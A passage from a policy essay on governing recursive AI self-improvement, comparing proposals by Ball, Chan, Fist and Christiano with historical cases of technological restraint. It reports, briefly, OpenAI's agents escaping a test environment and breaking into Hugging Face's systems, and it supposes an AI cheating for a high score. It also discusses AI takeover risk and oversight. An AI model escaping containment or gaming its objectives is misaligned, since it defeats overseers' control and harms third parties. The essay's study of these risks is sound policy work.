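- A requirement to use the best available technology can slow innovation, because a company that invents something better may only give regulators a reason to make it spend more.

The biotechnology model had favourable conditions. Most of the scientists worked openly, a public agency could withhold their funding, and the experiments proved less dangerous than many of them had feared. The guidelines did not reach secret state programmes such as the Soviet Union's, so although the precedent is encouraging about governing scientists, it is little help in predicting whether military programmes can be governed.

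### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who now works at OpenAI, made a similar distinction for AI in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in November 2026. He calls recursion weak when a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron to make more iron and railways carried the materials for new railways. Recursion would be strong if a technology planned and developed its successor on its own. Ball thinks this has never happened. Even humans don't do it, because each generation passes on knowledge to its children but does not design better brains for them.

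Ball would forbid companies from handing control of AI development to AI. He wants people to stay in charge "not just in name but in actual fact", and he supports laws to enforce this worldwide. But he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, something researchers have done for years.

His first reason is that a system that can design dangerous chemicals can also design useful materials. Second, the software flaws that AI finds already exist, and hostile governments may already know about them. Third, every leading company's safety plan relies on AI to watch other AI systems for misbehaviour, strengthen security and help with alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their makers intend. A ban might therefore make AI less safe.

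Ball expects that even weak recursion could make AI improve faster than ever before over the next year or so, and increase the danger in cryptography, biomedicine and chemistry. He would require the largest companies to admit outside evaluators to their development teams, disclose worrying incidents even when nobody was hurt, maintain strong security and submit to audits.

Ball models the audits on company accounting in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2026. Investors trust a company's accounts because private auditors check them against standards written by a private body under a federal regulator. Ball wants similar organisations to check whether AI companies follow their own safety policies. He thinks these audits could be cheap, since auditors charge public companies less than 0.1 per cent of revenue on average. He got that figure mainly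 by having an OpenAI coding tool analyse regulatory filings.

Ball did not want the government to write technical standards for AI safety, because he thought officials would probably make existing practice worse. He acknowledged that private verifiers could fail too. Their fees might keep new companies out of the market, the industry might capture them, or verification might turn into box-ticking. He has interests on more than one side of this question. He now works at OpenAI, and in February he was advising a verification institute and held a small stake in an AI insurance start-up.

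### Preparing before a crisis

Chan and colleagues would give governments a larger part. Their paper sets three priorities, and under each it lists measures for policymakers to consider.

| Priority | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Find out how far automation has gone | Require standard reports on AI's share of research, the pace of progress, oversight and incidents; have outsiders evaluate AI systems before companies use them internally; place auditors inside some companies |
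| Steer and limit an acceleration | Make further development depend on adequate safety measures, or limit how far capabilities may rise in a given period; build tools to verify agreements; prepare ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres; confine some work to isolated networks |
| Adapt to the effects | Write emergency plans; bring AI safely into government work; make sure government AI respects legal limits; give citizens AI tools to detect and contest abuses; fund defences against engineered diseases |

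Resident auditors would be unusual in the software industry, but some other industries already have them. Chan and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, and the agency that supervises national banks. Chan and colleagues would apply the strictest duties to companies whose systems lead in AI research or pass a capability threshold. To reduce the risk of war, they want countries to share information about incidents, negotiate limits on destabilising systems and state whether they would try to deter a rival from scaling up automated research.

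Governments could abuse some of these powers. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except one it favoured. The checks they propose on the state's own use of AI are partly a response to this risk, but they would have to be in place before the government gained the power to pause research.

A RAND Corporation paper supports the emphasis on reporting. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find no systematic reporting on how much research AI systems perform, how much compute goes to experiments they direct, or how much of the improvement in new models comes from AI-generated ideas. Because so much is uncertain, they look for policies that would work well whether progress is fast or slow.

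They also identify a security problem that exists however fast AI improves. AI agents doing research inside a company have an insider's access to its most sensitive code, data and models, and an attacker who compromised an agent could subtly influence the systems it helps to build.

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, considers when a government should intervene. It was written after more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to pace automated AI research. The report criticises "pacing" as vague and defines it conditionally. Experts would first specify which automated research activities could cause severe harm, and at what threshold. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move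 staff and compute from those activities to safety research, protection for society, or wider use of existing AI. Under this proposal, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

Fist and colleagues do not think automation has yet reached the point that would justify this. For now they recommend 23 preparatory measures, which Fist and Khan, in a shorter version of the argument for the newsletter *Noahpinion*, call "low-regret". Each measure has to meet five conditions:

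1. It targets only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It does as little as possible to slow the spread of existing AI.
3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear.
4. It does not put cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage.
5. It does not create a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse.

One recommendation is to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. CAISI would place staff inside AI companies. Others include tighter controls on chip exports, a data centre built so that outsiders can verify what it is doing, and joint work with China on guidelines for rapid gains in capability. The list also includes better defences against cyberattacks and epidemics, which would be worth having even if AI research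 never accelerated.

Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider mandatory reports on automation to governments and auditors, but Fist and colleagues want companies to publish most of that information voluntarily. They would impose legal duties only for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave. Voluntary reporting is a weak source of warning because a company that is secretly far ahead has the most reason to keep quiet. Confidential reports to an auditor would reveal less to competitors than publication would, which partly answers the commercial objection to mandatory reporting.

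The low-regret test also has a limitation. It selects measures that would do little harm if the danger proved unreal, which excludes a binding limit on AI research. If the danger is real, governments may need such a limit. Fist and colleagues propose that CAISI prepare guidelines for such an emergency in advance. But CAISI would still have to set the thresholds, which are the hardest part of the scheme and the part on which experts are most likely to disagree.

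### Christiano's case for slowing now

Paul Christiano thinks there may not be time to prepare at the current pace of development. He co-invented a training method that made ChatGPT possible, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In his Hinton Lectures of November 2026, he argued that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management they need to slow down later, when it matters most.

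Christiano's reasoning starts from the possibility that automated research will soon produce AI systems that people cannot control. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as giving about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. At some point, developers would have to stop or hold a system back. Christiano fears that they would find this very difficult, because security at the leading companies is too weak. While a company waited, somebody might steal its system or the techniques for building it. The company would then be in a close race with a thief who was probably less careful, and it could not keep waiting. Christiano also doubts that present methods of risk assessment would reliably reveal that things were going wrong.

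Slowing down would lengthen the breakout time, while better monitoring and security would speed up detection and response. Acting early matters because a theft today would do less harm than the theft of a much more powerful system. It also helps with an apparent circularity in the argument, which is that a slowdown needs governance, and weak governance is one of Christiano's reasons for wanting a slowdown. A company that slows now does not yet have a system that every intelligence service wants, so it can manage with weaker institutions than it would need later.

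Christiano says that he has no quantitative model behind his estimates and no similar events to compare them with. A reader who expects the danger later has less reason to accept an immediate slowdown. Zvi, a blogger who largely shares his alarm, lists several ways his takeover scenario could end well. For example, an AI system that cheated to get a high score might stop once it had one, or people might notice the problem while they could still fix it.

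The losses from slowing AI development would include whatever better AI could have contributed to medicine and economic growth, as Fist and colleagues stress. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, replies that companies could stop building more powerful systems tomorrow and everyone could go on using today's, whose benefits people have hardly begun to exploit. This is a good answer to the fear of losing what AI already offers, but patients would still go without any cure that only a stronger system would find.

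### What the law requires inside AI companies

Most of these proposals concern AI that a company uses internally before, or instead of, selling it. Ball points out that two American state laws already cover risks from such use, including loss of control. California's SB 53 and New York's very similar RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to document how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

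Neither law sets a safety standard that companies must meet or provides for anyone to check that companies follow the policies they publish. Ball sees the lack of standards as partly a strength, since nobody yet knows the right ones. The lack of checks troubles him more. Early drafts of both laws required audits but left open who would conduct them, what qualifications the auditors would need and how they would stay independent of the companies. Legislators dropped the audit requirements, and Ball thinks they were probably right to.

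Within a day of OpenAI releasing a new coding model in February 2026, a campaign group called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53. Ball declined to judge the accusation because he was advising on a report about the law, but he said that people were arguing about it online because no trusted body existed to settle it.

Fist and colleagues also find that neither law requires any disclosure specific to automated research. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fist and colleagues, neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

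Developers can use the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Chan and colleagues cite the code and the two state laws when they conclude that current reporting rules either cover internal AI research inadequately or do not specify which indicators companies must report.

Several bills in Congress would fill some of the gaps. Fist and colleagues describe three that were pending in August 2026:

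- The FRONTIER Act would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and say whether internal use was involved. They would also send the Department of Commerce regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on internal models, including any that showed, without prompting, that they could materially accelerate or automate AI research.
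- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report dangers to the public, security weaknesses or violations of the law.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the much more restrictive Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* lists the proposal among its references.

Some of the movement since October has come from the companies. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that by early December OpenAI had announced that it would admit outside evaluators in some form. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published five elements he thinks AI legislation should contain, along with steps his company was already taking on its own.

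### Whether weak recursion has a visible end

Ball's distinction is useful to a regulator only if someone can tell when a company has passed from weak recursion to strong. Observers already interpret the same work differently. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, some regard AI-assisted research as the beginning of Good's feedback loop, while others see researchers using an ordinary tool.

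A November 2026 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Ball suspects that human researchers specified those tasks, following objectives set by managers and executives, so he counts the result as good evidence of weak recursion and almost no evidence of strong recursion. Sarma and colleagues likewise report that no disclosed AI system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

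Outsiders can't check this very far. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) notes that Anthropic commissioned the study shortly before the company was due to go public. Anthropic also redacted the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it might help competitors.

The figures that companies do publish change gradually. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 1 per cent of the company's research work under only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August. If that share reaches 60 per cent and then 90, the company will have handed over a few more tasks at each step because AI does them better, and no single step will look like the moment people gave up control.

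People may also lose the ability to exercise the authority they keep. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who take less part in the work could lose the expertise to find and correct its faults. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano expects people to find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow before long, and to depend on AI to review other AI. An executive who approves a research plan she can't evaluate is in charge only in name, and Ball wants the law to prevent this.

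A defender of the distinction can reply that laws often draw lines across a continuum. The 20 per cent line for uranium enrichment is useful because everybody applies the same one, even though uranium doesn't change abruptly at that point. Regulators could also increase a company's duties in stages as automation rises, so the exact position of any one line would matter less.

The reply shows that a boundary need not be natural. It must still be measurable, and inspectors can measure enrichment much more easily than practical human control. As a partial measure, Fist and colleagues suggest tracking how often people review or intervene in each type of task they delegate to AI. A company could satisfy this measure with reviews that nobody takes seriously, so an auditor would also need to examine some of them.

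A more serious problem is that some of the danger comes from weak recursion, which Ball himself says could greatly increase the risks from AI within about a year. A ban on strong recursion would not help if dangerous capabilities grew faster than society's defences while people were still directing every project. Limits on the pace of capability gains, which Chan and colleagues suggest considering, would address that case directly, but they would also restrict some of the ordinary research that Ball wants to protect. Addressing both dangers would require a rule about human control and a separate limit triggered by the speed of capability gains.

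### Whether voluntary rules bind the actors who matter

The Foresight guideline binds only those who agree to it. A nanotechnologist who accepts it probably never wanted to build a free-living replicator, and a government that wanted one as a weapon would not sign. No one has yet had a working replicator to give up, so the guideline's survival since 2000 is no evidence that it would restrain anybody.

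Voluntary rules for AI have already come under commercial pressure. In 2025, OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rodriguez explains that a company that holds back for a week may lose customers, investors and researchers to a rival, so no company wants to slow down first, even if all of them would prefer a general slowdown. She also reports that OpenAI released its Astra model after outside testers told the company they could not tell whether it was safe.

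A promise can be unenforceable even when the government is involved. In September 2026, the leaders of major technology companies signed a White House accord. Zvi's *AI #188* reports that the accord called for embedded evaluators and allowed the companies to meet and agree on safety standards. It was described as "morally binding", so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

But voluntary rules can later become legally binding. Ball notes that OpenAI's published safety policy was voluntary for more than two years before SB 53 required the company to follow it. The National Institutes of Health similarly made the biologists' precautions a condition of its grants. In both cases the regulator could adopt rules that people in the field had already written and tried.

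But SB 53 lets each company decide what its policy contains. If the policy allows the company to relax its safeguards when a rival does, the company can do so without breaking its own rules. Closing that gap would take a minimum standard set by someone other than the companies.

Insurance could provide some of the missing pressure. Ball suggests that an insurer might cover an AI company against some legal liabilities only if independent verifiers had approved its practices. This would need no new law, but it would matter only to companies that expected courts to hold them liable. Insurance also couldn't cover a catastrophe large enough to destroy the insurer or the courts.

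Within one country, ordinary legal action may be enough to enforce a limit on AI research, because the leading developers are few and easy to find. Fist and colleagues think the American government might be able to do this today without any new technology. They do not think a domestic rule would be enough, because a foreign competitor could gain a great deal by continuing its research. They expect countries would probably need stronger verification before they trusted each other to stop.

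## Whether being able to build something means it must be built

Every proposal to ban, limit or slow a technology assumes that people who can build something might decide not to. Sceptics often answer that if a machine is possible, somebody will build it, so deciding not to is pointless. This may be a prediction that people will eventually build whatever they can. It may be practical advice that we had better build the machine because others will. Or it may be the ethical claim that people ought to build whatever they can.

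These claims are independent. Someone can be certain that a state will one day develop a new nerve gas without wanting their own country to do so or thinking that anybody should. Drexler went from the prediction to the advice when he argued that because nobody could prevent assemblers, the democracies should keep the lead in developing them. Joy's call for relinquishment makes sense only if the prediction is false, or at least stays false long enough to matter.

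### The prediction

The most careful version of the prediction is the technological completion conjecture. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectures that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. On this view, research priorities affect the order in which capabilities arrive but not, in the end, which ones arrive. A capability that nobody works on directly may still arrive by a roundabout route, or instruments and general understanding may improve until developing it takes very little effort.

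Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of effort. Or a technology might be within reach but never be developed, even as other research continued, which is what a permanent relinquishment would have to achieve.

A ban that held for three hundred years would not refute the conjecture, because it sets no deadline and somebody might still build the technology later. This makes it a poor argument against a pause or a treaty that only has to hold until the technology is safe. The conjecture also concerns capabilities, and people can often get the same capability from more than one device. For example, they might learn to manufacture with atomic precision using machines that copy themselves only inside a factory, and never make a replicator that operates outdoors.

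Bostrom adds that having a capability does not imply using it. This is less comforting if an AI system's makers cannot restrain it, since building it might be enough to cause harm.

In 2015, Allan Dafoe, a social scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, proposed a mechanism that could make the prediction come true much sooner, which he called military–economic adaptationism. A community can choose whether to adopt a new technology, but it must compete for the resources its way of life needs. Once one group adopts something that gives it an advantage, the others must eventually follow or lose ground. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Dafoe responded to an old saying that technology merely opens a door by adding that it is "military–economic competition that forces us through".

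His main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for some 250 years, gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot how. In other accounts the loss was less complete, since many domains kept old matchlocks. In 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry arrived from the United States with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to come back with more ships. Within about fifteen years the shogunate had fallen, and the new government was learning all it could about Western industry.

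Japan gave way because another country already had the ships. Dafoe's mechanism explains well why a useful technology spreads once somebody has adopted it, but it is less help in judging whether anyone has to adopt it first. Japan's choice also lasted about two centuries, although being an island helped.

However, competition can influence governments before the technology exists, if leaders imagine what a rival might do with it. Dafoe compares this foresight to a wind tunnel, which lets engineers test a wing without crashing an aeroplane. He accepts that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, but finds that a warning about falling behind an adversary can still spur governments to act. Such a warning can push countries towards RSI even though no country has yet faced a rival that has it.

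Competition gives people a reason to adopt technologies that help them compete, but not ones that would destroy them, unless they misjudge the danger. Dafoe's mechanism therefore gives much stronger reason to expect controllable weapons built with MNT than to expect gray goo. Whether it also gives reason to expect RSI depends on whether developers expect to stay in control.

A clear counterexample to Dafoe's account would be a technology that offered a large advantage and that several rivals could build, but that all of them left alone for generations while they went on competing. A defender of the account could always reply that such a technology can't have been very useful. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, warns against this kind of reply in *No True Scotland*, an essay mainly about premodern societies. He argues that if historians keep finding reasons to exclude cases that don't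 fit, no evidence could prove their theories of technological progress wrong.

Believing the prediction may also help make it true. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but "the fact that influential people believe that it does ...". A government convinced that its rival is bound to build something has a reason to start at once, and the rival may then start for the same reason.

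### What people have left unbuilt

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) points out that the world pursues hardly any of the technologies it could, because most possible machines are useless. She argues that if a superhuman AI would very probably kill the people who built it, it is useless too, and people would build one only because of a mistake.

That argument won't persuade a developer who thinks the danger is small, so Grace also lists valuable technologies whose development slowed because of concerns about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. Countries have barely pursued the genetic modification of people, although she thinks it would make a country more competitive and knows of no explicit agreement between countries not to do it.

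Useful inventions can go undeveloped for years even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed a mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. Grace infers that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think. Penicillin was eventually developed, so the example doesn't support hopes for permanent restraint, but an eleven-year delay would be very valuable to people who want more time to prepare for recursive self-improvement.

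Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) collects cases from industrial and military history of technologies that were neglected or abandoned. English inventors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, known as "death dust". States began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

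Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint has been. They remember dangerous new weapons and failures of arms control, but weapons that nobody built get little attention. People who do learn about one tend to assume that it would never have worked, and that governments would have raced to build it if it had.

Maas's list should be discounted somewhat, since several of the projects ended because they cost too much, looked redundant or lost a bureaucratic fight. He finds only a few cases in which states seem to have held back because of risks, treaties or public pressure. Dafoe thinks stories about neglected alternatives are probably often overstated, because the path people took was usually the more practical one. Maas has also compiled a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, but says many still need much more analysis.

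Even after this discounting, the record is hard to reconcile with the crude version of the prediction, that powerful states and companies soon build anything that might give them an advantage. It does not count against Bostrom's version, because any of these projects could still be revived.

### Building it because others will

The advice to build a technology because others will build it needs more support than a general belief in progress. It depends on there being particular rivals who will build the technology soon, whatever we do, and on some reason to expect that we would be better off if we had it too. If the rivals are working mainly because they fear our programme, stopping ours might stop theirs. If the technology endangers its owner as much as anybody else, a second project may only add a second chance of disaster.

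The Manhattan Project shows how the first assumption can fail. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Germany never made the industrial effort that a bomb required, and by late 1944 the Allies had good evidence of this. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Their fear had been reasonable when the work began, but by the time it proved unfounded, there were other reasons to continue, including the war with Japan.

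Grace objects to the word "we" in such arguments. People who use it generally mean the United States, or a community of AI safety researchers, and overlook what everyone else could do. She points out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from restricting AI, then China is very well placed to propose that both slow down. Whether one country should race if the other does depends on the odds of disaster and how much the winner would gain. In Grace's own rough models, racing is the better choice less often than intuition suggests.

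The prudential argument is much more persuasive for RSI than for MNT, because several well-funded companies are visibly competing on RSI. No government or company appears to be close to a working assembler, so a country that declined to fund one would have little reason to think a rival would build one first.

### Building it because we can

Few people explicitly defend the ethical claim that whatever can be built must be built, because a single counterexample refutes it. For example, even if Teller's bomb was possible, that was no reason for anybody to build it.

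The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that growing technical power calls for more restraint. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, he wrote that earlier systems of ethics dealt mainly with actions whose effects were close at hand, and could take for granted that there would always be people. Modern technology can damage the whole biosphere and might end human life, so Jonas proposed a new imperative to act so that the effects of one's actions are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He held that power creates a duty to look after whatever it puts at risk, and he modeled this duty on a parent's responsibility for a newborn child.

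Jonas also wanted decision-makers to give a forecast of disaster more weight than a forecast of great benefit when the stakes are high enough, because nobody can reliably predict the distant effects of a new technology. He thought people may gamble with what belongs to them, but may not risk the existence of humanity for an improvement, however large.

A critic can agree that being able to build something is no reason to build it, but still argue that its benefits are a reason, because delay leads to deaths. According to Grace, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. A vaccine might have failed anyway, so nobody can say how many of these deaths the ban caused. But officials who considered only the danger of the trials would have ignored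 all of those deaths.

Maas notes that even the philosophers most worried about AI's long-term risks have generally wanted advanced AI to exist eventually, because safe systems could bring great wealth and help people survive other catastrophes. Grace observes that a delay might matter little to future generations, but people alive now could die just before a cure arrives.

I think of this as the point where Jonas's rule needs help from other considerations.

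Whether to build depends partly on whether people could recover from the harm and whether a safer route leads to the same benefit. The deaths caused by a delay are irreversible, but later generations could still change the decision, which extinction would prevent. The case for building is therefore much stronger against a permanent ban than against a pause. A permanent ban on all advanced AI or all molecular manufacturing would give up every benefit of the banned technology, including any protection from the natural dangers that worried Hughes, so Jonas's own concern for human survival would count against it.

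For MNT, a ban limited to free-living replicators avoids most of this conflict. RSI is a harder case because the same acceleration that might produce a cure ten years early might also leave people unable to oversee the systems producing it.

### Five attempts at restraint

The cases below vary in how much people wanted the technology and in how easily they could have cheated.

| What people held back | Strength of demand | Who could defect | Visibility of defection | What happened |
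|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain experiments combining DNA from different organisms, 1974–75 | Strong among scientists; commercial interest was just beginning | A small number of laboratories | Fairly high, in a small field that published its results | No known breach; work resumed under safety rules |
| Biological weapons, under the convention of 1972 | Weak in the United States, strong in the Soviet Union | Any state with a capable biological industry | Low, with ordinary equipment and no inspections | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
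| Heritable editing of human embryos | Modest, since embryo screening already helps many couples | Skilled scientists with access to a fertility clinic | Low, unless the scientist or a colleague talks | He Jiankui announced edited twins in 2018 and went to prison |
| Nuclear weapons in additional states | Strong for states with dangerous enemies, weaker for those with nuclear-armed allies | Dozens of industrial states | Moderate, because of large plants and inspections | Nine states have them, far fewer than many people feared |
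| Mirror bacteria, since December 2024 | Weak so far | Nobody yet; later, advanced laboratories in many countries | Low, with few reliable warning signs | Nobody has made one |

The biologists' moratorium, which ended at Asilomar, rested on a published letter with no legal force, and the scientists expected to resume their experiments. Competition strained the rules that followed. In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier before the National Institutes of Health had certified it. By 1982, patients could buy human insulin made by bacteria.

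The moratorium is thus a precedent for pacing research but not for relinquishing it. It applies only partly to RSI, because AI companies have far more money at stake than the biologists did and keep much of their work secret. It would apply better to MNT if the first replicators came out of open academic research.

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty and without knowing whether other countries would follow. It did not restart its programme after anthrax from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed more than sixty people in 1979, although American officials suspected a treaty violation. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 described a Soviet programme that employed tens of thousands of people, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

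The United States continued to forgo biological weapons while the Soviet Union cheated, largely because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and saw little need for biological ones as well. A government that gave up RSI might have no comparable substitute. The Soviet cheating is more worrying for MNT than for RSI, because a laboratory working on assemblers might look as innocent as a vaccine factory. A secret RSI programme would at least need a great deal of compute, whereas the Soviet biologists needed nothing equivalent.

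He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced in November 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Grace treats the case as an exception to a broad pattern of restraint, and no clinic openly offered the procedure in the years just after it. But the twins became known partly because He Jiankui wanted recognition, and someone who wanted only the result could have kept quiet for longer.

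The norm against embryo editing could also survive a breach, because He Jiankui's experiment directly affected only a handful of people. A norm against building free-living replicators or AI systems beyond human control might not survive even one. A country that edited embryos to gain an advantage would also have to wait twenty years for the children to grow up, while a company might gain from automated AI research within months.

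Nuclear weapons are the best evidence against the prediction, because everybody knew they worked and many states could have built them. In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Today there are nine. Sweden gave up its programme, and South Africa built several bombs and dismantled them.

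Kennedy's forecast was partly a warning, made while he was seeking a ban on nuclear tests. Governments acted on the danger, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. American allies also had less need for their own weapons because they could rely on America's. Yet the treaty mostly restrained latecomers, and none of the five states it recognises as nuclear powers has disarmed. For RSI, it is a better model for stopping others from catching up once the leaders have agreed on limits than for getting the leaders to agree. For MNT, it would be most useful if building early assemblers required a rare component or a large plant, as building bombs does.

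### Mirror life

The most recent attempt at restraint concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms. RAND's *Mirror Life* explains that natural DNA and RNA are right-handed and proteins are left-handed. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of each. Immune systems, predators and most medicines depend on the natural forms, so a mirror bacterium might evade them and spread through the biosphere.

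In December 2024, a group of scientists published a warning about mirror organisms in *Science*, together with a 299-page technical report. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of them had regarded making such organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis persuaded them of the danger. The group estimated that the ability to make one was at least a decade away. The RAND Corporation's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years.

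The danger remains uncertain. A mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use. British scientific advisers have noted that its reversed structure might help it escape the immune system but also hinder some of the ways bacteria infect cells, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report from kz24.news. The report also describes an international conference on the subject in Singapore in September 2026, so the discussion has moved well beyond the original group.

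RAND wants to prevent anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life. Its researchers reject the usual approach of watching a technology develop and managing the harm, because it might already be too late after the first successful experiment. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a summary of their July 2026 strategy, says that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. It says somebody might go ahead because they reject the warnings, believe they could control the risk, or want a weapon. RAND recommends early cooperation with China and other scientific powers, and prefers openness to secrecy because the materials and skills are available around the world.

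The Straits Times article proposes fairly narrow restrictions. It calls for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA and limiting work aimed at creating mirror organisms, while leaving scientists free to make individual mirror molecules, some of which could become long-lasting drugs. Even so, Ireland (2026) finds in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing mirror life is proving harder than the near-agreement among experts would suggest.

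Mirror life is the closest biological parallel to Drexler's free-living replicator. Both would copy themselves, both might escape the organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check, and people could have most of the related benefits without either. The scientists' change of mind is good evidence that experts can abandon an ambition because of its risks, before any accident. But they gave up something that was at least ten years away and had no market, and nobody has yet had to turn down a mirror cell that was nearly finished. The parallel with RSI is weaker, because companies already profit from the steps towards it and have not agreed that the goal is unacceptable.

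### Whether restraint succeeds only where it is cheap

People in these cases held back most readily when they had little to lose. The United States could do without germ weapons, most couples without embryo editing, and biologists without mirror bacteria. Anyone who simply counted the successes would overestimate the chances of restraining a technology that governments and companies badly want. Overlooking Maas's forgotten cases would lower the estimate, but this may not cancel the error, since many forgotten technologies probably had few supporters to begin with.

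Maas finds that states and companies gave up technologies voluntarily more easily when development was long and uncertain and brought no profits along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. In 2022 he judged these conditions absent or weaker for AI. Public unease, at least, has probably grown since then, as the bills in Congress and the petition from AI company employees suggest, but the profits from AI have grown too.

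Molecular nanotechnology fits his conditions better. Building an assembler would take years of uncertain work, and few products developed along the way would depend on having one. But neither the absence of assemblers nor the survival of the Foresight guideline is a success for restraint.

However, demand can change, sometimes through policy. Alliances made nuclear weapons less necessary for many countries. Evidence about the danger changed what some mirror biologists wanted. Maas suggests that, besides drafting treaties, legal scholars look for ways to influence how policymakers see AI or to steer investment in hardware. A narrow rule also meets less resistance than a broad one. Companies want AI that helps their researchers much more than they want AI that works without any human direction, so they would lose less from a ban on strong recursion than from a ban on all AI-assisted research.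 The difference would shrink if human direction became the main thing slowing a company down.

Restraint gets harder to maintain over time, though the older cases partly obscure this. Dafoe points out that important ideas about neural networks came long before computers were cheap enough to exploit them. Once they were, any doctoral student could experiment, and someone was likely to find the breakthrough. If the cost of RSI fell in the same way, a rule that now needs to bind a few companies might later have to bind thousands of people. Uranium enrichment has become easier too, but over decades, which gave inspectors time to adapt.

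## How fast AI could improve itself, and how much warning there would be

Regulators might have much less time to adapt to recursive self-improvement than inspectors had with uranium enrichment, because AI could speed up its own development. According to a standard equation from economics, once AI research is fully automated, progress might gradually slow down, or it might reach ten times today's pace in little more than a year. The outcome depends on a number that researchers have only begun to estimate, and a few companies hold most of the evidence about current progress.

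### How the feedback loop works

Suppose a company trains an AI system that can do part of its researchers' work. It runs many copies of the system, which propose changes to the training method, write code for experiments and analyse the results. The company uses the best changes to train a more capable system, or to run the old one more cheaply. Either way, it has more research labour, which it uses to look for further changes.

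If AI systems matched expert researchers, a single company could run the equivalent of millions of them. Chan and colleagues start from OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day would be equivalent to 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, they put the number between 2 million and 200 million, whereas leading companies employ thousands. They assume that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's systems, which may prove wrong.

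Even a workforce of that size might not keep speeding up progress. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, and fields such as computer chips, farming and drug development have needed more and more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress. Self-improvement accelerates only if better software adds research labour faster than new ideas become harder to find.

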